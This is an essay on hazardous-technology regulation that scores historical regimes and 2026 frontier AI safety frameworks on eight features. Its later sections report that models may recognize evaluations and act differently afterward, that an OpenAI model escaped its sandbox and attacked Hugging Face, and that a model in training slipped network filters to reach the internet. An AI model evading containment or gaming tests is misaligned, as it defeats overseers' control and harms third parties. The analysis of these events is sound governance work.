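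Many scientists object that EU law regulates how a plant is made rather than the plant itself. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the law exempts the resulting plants from its approval process. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covers plants made with newer mutation techniques. A breeder who changes one chosen letter of a plant's DNA therefore faces a full risk assessment, while one who causes many random mutations does not. The European Commission had concluded in 2010, after reviewing more than 130 EU-funded research projects, that modified organisms are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants.

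If that is right, the regime prevented little harm, while harvests were lost and research moved elsewhere. Defenders can reply that food safety is only part of the issue. Crops that tolerate weedkiller have led many American farmers to rely on a few chemicals, and weeds have evolved resistance to them. But a conventionally bred crop with the same trait would raise the same concern, so this is a reason to examine particular traits.

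### The 2026 rules on gene editing

The EU has now accepted part of the scientists' argument. In June 2026 it adopted a regulation on plants made with new genomic techniques, which change a plant's own DNA at chosen points or add genes from plants it could breed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories.

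| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | A limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorization |
| Labels | On seed bags | On all products |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

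According to the European Commission, the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and all these plants remain under the old law until then. The Commission still has to decide what evidence a company must provide to show that its plant belongs in category 1. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the crops on sale or well advanced outside the EU.

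Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Nearly all the modified crops on American farms have one or both of these traits. European farmers may soon grow edited wheat and potatoes, but crops with these traits, which account for the gap with the United States, will still need approval from governments that have refused it for more than 20 years.

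## Features that separate enabling from constraining regimes

A regime's effect seems to depend partly on who has to prove what and on whether anybody can refuse a product. For example, European ministers could refuse a genetically modified maize that their own scientists had found safe, while American cigarette companies could sell a "light" brand without showing anyone that it was safer. The burden of proof and the power to refuse are two of eight features that might separate constraining regimes from enabling ones. Each feature is framed as a question, and a "yes" should, on the face of it, mean more constraint.

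- Judge: is the judge independent of those who do or promote the activity? An agency that funds the work doesn't qualify.
- Proof: must the developer prove safety before starting, or must others prove danger?
- Stop: is there a stop condition that an outsider can trigger? An outsider is somebody other than the developer and the regulator, such as a court, a town or another country.
- Cap: do the rules limit the total amount of the activity, or only the risk per unit?
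- Measure: does the thing that regulators measure track real harm?
- Refuse: may the review ask whether the activity should happen at all, even if it meets every technical standard?
- Tighten: do the rules tighten as well as loosen with experience?
- Pay: does whoever causes harm bear most of the cost?

In the table, Y and N stand for yes and no, and a question mark means that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

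| Regime | Effect | Judge | Proof | Stop | Cap | Measure | Refuse | Tighten | Pay | Why some answers are contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US levees | Enabling | N | N | N | N | N | N | Y? | N | Later laws may have curbed building behind levees |
| NIH recombinant DNA guidelines | Enabling | N? | N? | N? | N | N | N? | N | N | Cambridge had an independent board and could halt or refuse the work; NIH wanted data on weakened strains |
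| US high-containment laboratories | Enabling, weakly | N | N? | N? | N | N | N | Y | N | Laboratories with select agents had to show compliance; a watchdog's records request led to one suspension |
| Gain-of-function review, 2017–25 | Unclear | N? | Y | N | N | N | Y | Y | N | HHS reviewers were separate from NIH but in the same department |
| US nuclear licensing to 1970 | Enabling | N | Y | N | N | N | N | Y? | N | The AEC added many design criteria but relaxed one on containment |
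| US nuclear licensing, 1971–2024 | Constraining | Y? | Y | Y | N | N? | Y? | Y | N | The NRC took over only in 1975; risk estimates ranked dangers better than they measured them; environmental reviews could ask whether a plant was needed |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Enabling | Y? | N | N | N | N | N | N | N? | The FTC was independent but used the industry's test settings; states won large settlements in 1998 |
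| 1963 test ban treaty | Unclear | N | N | N | N? | Y? | N | Y? | N | The cap was zero above ground but unlimited below it; fallout tracked harm from tests, not from weapons; later treaties did the tightening |
| Montreal Protocol | Constraining | Y? | N? | Y? | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Governments judged one another, but outside scientists measured the air; only users who wanted exemptions had to make a case; a majority could bind a member that objected |
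| US drug approval since 1962 | Constraining | Y | Y | N | N | Y? | Y | Y | Y? | Trials can miss rare harms; injured patients can sue, with mixed success |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unclear | N | N | N | Y | N | Y? | N | N | The ban answers the question in advance instead of leaving it to a review |
| EU rules on modified crops | Constraining | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y | Y | Y? | Liability for contaminating a neighbour's crop varies by country |

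### Testing the features

None of the eight features is both necessary and sufficient for a regime to constrain an activity. A feature is necessary if every regime that constrained an activity had it, and sufficient if every regime that had it constrained an activity.

The power to refuse comes closest to separating the two kinds of regime. All four constraining regimes had it, and none of the five enabling ones did, at least at the national level. But reviewers can only refuse what they are shown. The power to refuse didn't stop the Soviet Union from continuing to make biological weapons in secret, and it achieved little in gain-of-function review because few proposals ever reached that stage.

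An independent judge also looks necessary, since all four constraining regimes had one, but low-tar cigarettes show that it isn't sufficient. The FTC was independent of the tobacco companies, yet its test had so little to do with how people smoke that this independence didn't help smokers.

All three regimes that let outsiders trigger a halt were constraining. A regime can also be constraining without this feature, as drug approval was, because the FDA could hold back a medicine by itself.

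The city of Cambridge is the strongest counterexample to treating these three features as signs of a constraining regime. It had all three during the recombinant DNA dispute and then attracted biotechnology companies. People have more reason to trust an approval from a body that could have refused, and the FDA's claim that the 1962 law raised confidence in medicines relies on the same logic. The features therefore determine whether a regime can constrain an activity. Whether it does depends on what its decision-makers conclude about the hazard, and Cambridge's board seems to have judged this one correctly.

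Nuclear power offers a comparison within one country and one technology. Between the AEC's early licensing and the regime that followed, only these same three answers changed from no to yes. The comparison would be close to a controlled experiment, except that growth in electricity demand slowed at about the same time and reactor orders doubled in the two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer matters less than its supporters tend to assume. The AEC required every applicant to prove that a plant was safe, but only against accidents its experts considered credible. The Montreal Protocol constrained CFCs without putting that burden mainly on their makers. Critics worry that regulators will hold back something harmless because nobody can prove it safe. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 alleged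 cases of needless precaution and accepted only four: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. The low count offers limited reassurance, since the agency excluded some of the other 84 because the science was unsettled, and a count of false alarms doesn't include patients who died waiting for a useful drug.

All the constraining regimes tightened their rules at some point, but so did three of the enabling ones. The rules for each unit can get stricter while the number of units grows. In 2002, for example, the United States began registering laboratories that held dangerous germs, just as it started paying for many more such laboratories.

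A cap on the total is the only feature that directly limits aggregate risk, but it is rare. Three of the four constraining regimes had no cap, and a cap alone isn't enough. The Biological Weapons Convention set its cap at zero but provided no way to verify compliance. The Montreal Protocol's cap worked partly because scientists could check it by sampling the air.

How accurately a regime measures danger has more effect on whether its constraints are worthwhile than on whether it imposes any. European law held back genetically modified crops, though it regulated them by how breeders made them, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A regime that measures danger badly can restrict something harmless or permit something deadly.

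Liability for harm was not necessary to constrain CFCs or reactors. The best evidence that it matters is the Price–Anderson Act's cap on liability, which reactor manufacturers had demanded. Research on toxic releases by American industry, conducted by Paul Stretesky and colleagues and summarized in The Society Pages, provides some further evidence. Releases fell both where companies policed themselves and where the government prosecuted polluters, but the link with prosecution was stronger.

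### Circumstances that no rule controls

Some apparent successes of regulation may be due to luck. Any restriction is easier to accept when there is a cheap substitute, and utilities that gave up on reactors had one in coal. But a substitute doesn't help if nobody has a reason to use it. When American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts considered it cleaner, according to the European Environment Agency. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in both the United States and Europe.

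Large profits make a technology harder to constrain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds few close precedents for rules holding back a technology with enormous economic gains. One of its closest examples is England's failed attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad. But few hazardous technologies are that profitable, and American reactors had stopped looking like a good investment before the strictest rules arrived.

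Military rivalry helps explain why the generals demanded more underground tests in 1963 and why the Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons, but it doesn't always prevent restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, and that states dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. It was easier to stop when development would take a long time with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. Maas also warns that motives are hard to determine. A government may have dropped a weapon because it was dangerous, it cost too much, or two ministries were fighting over it.

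A visible disaster can lead people to restrict a hazardous activity or to expand it. Thalidomide led to stricter drug law, and the ozone hole led to lower limits on CFCs. But the anthrax letters led to more laboratories handling anthrax, and Hurricane Katrina led to new levees. After a disaster people want protection, and the result depends on whether they think reducing or expanding the activity would protect them.

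These circumstances could account for much of the pattern in the table. CFC makers developed substitutes, American utilities faced weak demand, and European seed companies faced hostile shoppers. Drug approval is the exception, because the 1962 law held back new medicines even though they were profitable, patients wanted them, and they often had no substitute. The effect was larger than British conditions can explain, which makes drug approval the best evidence in the table that the rules themselves can constrain an activity.

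### Edelman on visible compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Companies responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written disciplinary policies. Once most large employers had them, lawyers and judges began to treat them as a sign that a company obeyed the law, whether or not they prevented discrimination. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity because the organizations subject to the law help decide what it means.

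If the theory applies to hazardous technology, an independent judge won't be enough, because a company with impressive procedures will tend to win where the judge can't observe the harm. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, praising the book, identified three conditions in which this happens: the law is ambiguous, outcomes have no clear measure, and lawyers or other intermediaries stand between the rule and the people who must follow it.

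The main evidence is *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), which analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the mere presence of the usual procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most when employees had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's intentions.

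*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then examined whether this deference affected who won. It counted a judge as deferring only if the opinion relied on a procedure without examining its quality at all. In the lower federal courts, the share of opinions with some deference rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. For each procedure that a judge deferred to, an employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds. The odds fell only slightly more for a procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

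This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases. Employees with weak claims might have lost anyway, and judges may see little need to examine an employer's policies when the claim is weak. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern among opinions written by the same judge, which rules out some explanations but not this one. The opinions also can't show whether anyone had discriminated.

Visible compliance can also change what organizations do. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that it sometimes improves equality at work, though market pressures and legal tradition usually prevent this. Krieger and colleagues agree that holding employers accountable for meeting numerical goals by a deadline puts more women and minorities into management. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act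 between 1993 and 2003. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor record.

A related study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, is harder to reconcile with Edelman's theory. It found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases and that regulators then inspected them less. Both effects appeared only among plants with clean records, so regulators apparently didn't take the other plants' promises at face value.

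The historical cases are similarly mixed. R.J. Reynolds defended the word "light" by citing an official test, as an employer might cite its grievance procedure, but the appeals court rejected the defence. In the Calvert Cliffs case, the judges refused to accept the AEC's paperwork as a substitute for environmental review. Both courts could compare the procedure with something specific, company files in the first case and a detailed statute in the second. A court may have less to compare it with under California's SB-53, which, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes AI developers liable for breaking commitments they wrote themselves.

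### Clarke on fantasy documents

After an Exxon tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the sociologist Lee Clarke went to study the response. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls learning at the public library in Valdez, where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

The oil industry claimed it could handle a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons), but in its planning documents it worked through a spill of only 4,000 barrels.

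| What happens to the oil | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Evaporates or weathers away | 400 |
| Collected by skimmers at sea | 1,000 |
| Dispersed | 1,000 |
| Reaches the shore and is recovered | 1,500 |
| Never recovered | 100 |

The industry was promising to recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would count 20% as a success, and says that nobody had achieved even that on open water. The planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to enormous ones. Regulators approved the plans without demanding realistic tests.

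In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke calls such plans fantasy documents and argues that organizations use them "to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe". The book draws on about a dozen cases, including the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. In a review, Guillén (2001) says the book's main contribution is to explain how organizations turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. They claim that a disaster nobody has managed is like one that people manage all the time, as when an electricity company bases its plan for a reactor accident on its experience with storms.

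Clarke's theory implies that a regime enables growth when it accepts plans for accidents too rare to practise on. The AEC's early licensing, with its "maximum credible accident", fits this pattern. After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke thought it highly likely that the companies had assumed their shallow-water methods would work in deep water, but acknowledged having no definitive details yet.

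Guillén complains that Clarke is inconsistent about how fantasy documents affect the organizations that write them. In some passages, organizations file the plan and carry on as before, but later in the book they believe it and become less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better evidence. The difference matters because carelessness among staff raises the risk per unit of activity. Even a plan that changes nothing inside the company can raise aggregate risk by persuading outsiders to permit more activity.

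Clarke's own example of Long Island shows how such a plan can backfire, because Suffolk County's refusal to take part in one helped to keep the Shoreham reactor shut. A plan may reassure people with little effort if only a regulator has to approve it, but when it needs the cooperation of the people at risk, they can obstruct the project by refusing to take part.

Clarke's recovery figures suggest checking whether anyone has ever done what a plan promises, at anything like the same scale. Anybody could apply this test in advance, so it is fairer than calling a plan a fantasy after it has failed.

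### How much can a dozen cases show?

Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, and the table contains 11 of them. The features also tend to occur together. All but three regimes had either both an independent judge and the power to refuse, or neither. Low-tar cigarettes had only the independent judge, while gain-of-function review and the Biological Weapons Convention had only the power to refuse. Any conclusion about which feature matters more therefore rests on these three regimes, two of which had unclear effects.

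Chance could produce a pattern this neat. Nine regimes had a reasonably clear effect, four of them constraining. If an irrelevant feature happened to be present in four of the nine, the probability that it would match exactly those four is 1 in 126. With eight such features, independent of one another, the probability that at least one would match is

1 − (125/126)^8 ≈ 6%.

That is low, but changing one contested answer weakens the result considerably. If American nuclear regulators had no real power to refuse licenses after 1971, the feature would be present in only three regimes, all constraining. An irrelevant feature present in three regimes would match as well with a probability of 4 in 84, and the chance that at least one of eight such features would do so is about 32%. Counting Cambridge as a separate regime would also end the perfect match. These calculations are generous to the result,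 because anyone who chooses the questions and scores the answers already knows how each regime turned out.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people write histories of hazards that grew large or regimes that became famous. Maas notes that technologies nobody built tend to appear in histories only as footnotes, so the most effective restraint may be the hardest to find. The European Environment Agency drew 12 lessons from an earlier set of 14 case studies, and several resemble the features here: keeping regulators independent of interested parties, allowing for real-world conditions, and questioning the claimed benefits. This agreement is encouraging but only weak confirmation. The agency acknowledges that early warnings were ignored in most of its cases, so it had few successes for comparison.

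The labels in the "Effect" column are also uncertain. The 1963 treaty and the NIH guidelines could each count as enabling or constraining, depending on what would have happened without them. If both counted as constraining, two of the six constraining regimes would have neither an independent judge nor the power to refuse, and those features would no longer look necessary for constraint.

Evidence from inside a case is less vulnerable to these problems because it doesn't depend on how many other regimes had the same feature. The Joint Chiefs set conditions for supporting the test ban, reactor manufacturers told Congress what they needed before they would build, and lenders around Boston asked for proof of a safety review.

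## How frontier AI safety frameworks compare on these features

Most leading AI developers publish a frontier AI safety framework, a policy that ties the safeguards a model needs to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels, called for stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous.

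### From threshold to decision

A framework works in four steps. The company first names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with a science degree to make a biological weapon. It then runs evaluations to test whether a new model has that ability. If the model has it, or the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. Finally, managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or release it.

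In Anthropic's original scheme, ASL-1 covered systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine didn't. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined.

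Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. In one evaluation, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, which describes Anthropic's tests, volunteers with Claude's help scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it did not conclude that this had happened. Before releasing the model, it added classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content) and tightened security against theft of the model.

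### Where the comparison with germs breaks down

Both systems match the strength of containment to the hazard and let people prepare early. A university can build a BSL-3 laboratory before it has any dangerous germs, and Anthropic designed its classifiers before it had a model that needed them.

But a scientist can look up how much containment anthrax needs before opening the vial. An AI model acquires its abilities during training, so the developer has to train it before finding out how much containment it needed. Reviewers of gain-of-function research face the same difficulty.

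Anthropic first relied on a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a threshold in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed one set of evaluations to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the requirement in the next version of the policy.

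Unlike germs, AI models may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. If so, a model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Machine tests of cigarette tar failed for a similar reason, because people did not smoke the way the machine did.

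Anthropic has since given up specifying precautions in advance, the most distinctive feature of the biosafety levels. It had promised to define each ASL before building models at the level below, but withdrew that promise in March 2025. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ASLs only for safeguards on existing models. For more capable models, Anthropic now considers a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about their safety.

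### How the stop condition changed

The 2023 policy implied that if Anthropic's models were about to outgrow its safeguards, it would have to pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic itself decided whether it had met this condition, and it could rewrite the policy.

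| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Implied a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; made the ability to survive and spread autonomously a prompt for more tests instead of an automatic trigger for safeguards |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define the next level early |
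| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the commitment to pause whatever competitors do; added regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause; let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
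| May 2026 | 3.3 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Redefined the threshold for automated research; limited the complete risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Anthropic explained the change in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

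Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research be able to argue that even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour and publish the findings, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

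Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither situation includes a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is what most worries Anthropic. In that case, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

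A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9), rather than 18.

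Version 3.4 clarified that AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing this second threshold, if other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate is not a sign of that. But this means a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without triggering the strictest part of the policy.

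Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended the new version, thought the old commitment had created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Evaluators have a strong reason not to find such a capability if finding one might halt the company's work. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it had never bound the company as tightly as many readers assumed.

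Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Pressure could affect a decision like this, though the episode doesn't show that anyone gave in to it. Karnofsky's argument also supports keeping the stop condition and having someone outside the company judge whether it has been met. In 1960 Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide's approval partly because she worked for the FDA and not for the company selling it.

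*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. This is a clearer stop condition than Anthropic now has. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from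 a board committee.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers manipulation and models that might resist human control. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it generally releases a model that has reached a threshold. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it does the same before large-scale internal use. The framework is more specific about release than about when training must stop.

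OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore brought its framework closer to theirs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, said which capabilities would make it pause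 development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

These percentages depend on how the criteria were chosen and weighted, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. The finding about missing pause conditions doesn't depend on the scoring, because it comes directly from the documents' text. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and made its pause condition weaker.

### What the law adds

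California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies. The law doesn't give the state power to block a model.

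Companies write the frameworks themselves, so a law that punishes broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic also keeps its RSP separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53. California can therefore hold Anthropic to the compliance document, but probably not to every commitment in the RSP.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the bill's only real stop condition.

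The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike drug makers in the United States, developers don't need approval before they release a model.

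### Scores on the eight features

The table scores the AI frameworks and laws on the same eight questions as the historical regimes, again with a question mark beside each contested answer.

| Regime | Judge | Proof | Stop | Cap | Measure | Refuse | Tighten | Pay | Why some answers are contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | N | N? | N | N | N? | Y? | Y | N | Anthropic must justify its risks, but sometimes after release; managers must ask whether benefits justify the risk, but answer the question themselves |
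| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | N | Y? | N | N | N? | N | Y? | N | OpenAI must show that safeguards work only once tests find danger; it dropped one category of risk in 2025 but later added safety cases |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | N | Y? | N | N | N? | N | Y | N | Safety cases are necessary only once tests find danger |
| California and New York laws | Y? | N | N | N | N | N | N? | N? | State officials are independent but mostly judge whether companies follow their own policies; fines punish violations rather than paying for harm |
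| EU AI Act | Y | N? | N? | N | N? | Y? | Y | N? | Companies must assess risks but need no prior approval; independent scientists can alert the Commission but cannot halt a model; a new product liability law covers software from 9 December 2026 |

All three companies have a question mark under "Measure" because a reassuring evaluation result is less informative if the model can recognize the test. Their evaluations do find some dangerous abilities, as with Claude Opus 4.

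None of the companies' frameworks has an independent judge or lets an outsider trigger a halt. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must hire an outside reviewer if a highly capable model is involved and the public report omits important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't veto the decision. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

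The EU's law comes closest to the historical constraining regimes, all of which had an independent judge and the power to refuse. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

No regime in the table caps the total amount of AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across all developers. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

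The burden of proof may be shifting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. The company treats complete safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

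### Who stopped development in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work in 2026, and the US government forced one withdrawal.

| Start | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Public access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Until 1 July |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | One OpenAI training run, followed by other work with its most capable models | Until 1 October |
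| November | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | General release of new frontier models by Anthropic | Until its misuse filters improve |

The government caused Anthropic's June withdrawal, which lasted 20 days, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not designed for reviewing AI safety. The models were already public, so Anthropic's managers had judged them fit for release. OpenAI then limited the release of another model at the government's request, even though an executive order that month had called for only a voluntary system and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

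The government could therefore refuse a model even though no law set out when it should do so. It could act quickly, but companies and the public had no published standard for judging its decision. Three months later, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a framework has had some effect. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the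 Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The framework named the danger and gave managers a reason to take it seriously before release. But they acted on preliminary evidence and an embarrassing accident, so the threshold doesn't fully explain their response. OpenAI later rated Astra as Critical, but reaching that threshold did not stop the company from releasing an updated version in November.

In September, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Managers made the decision, but they could identify the failed assumption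 from a written safety argument. The AEC, by contrast, kept licensing reactors after it could no longer assume the containment would hold.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These lasting improvements in containment reduce the risk from each training run but don't limit the number of runs.

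Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was mainly a manager's judgement. Amodei said the company had decided to require better security and alignment, meaning closer agreement between a model's behaviour and human intentions, before training began. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. The RSP allowed the delay, but neither of its two delay commitments clearly required it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP earlier that month, so the policy may have had some influence.

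*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the pause in general releases that accompanies the training delay. If the release pause lasts, it could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it postpones sales of models the company has already built. But a model that customers can't buy may still help Anthropic's researchers build the next one.

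Anthropic's 42-day training delay probably slows AI progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. He thinks the model behind the estimate somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and continued its other research.

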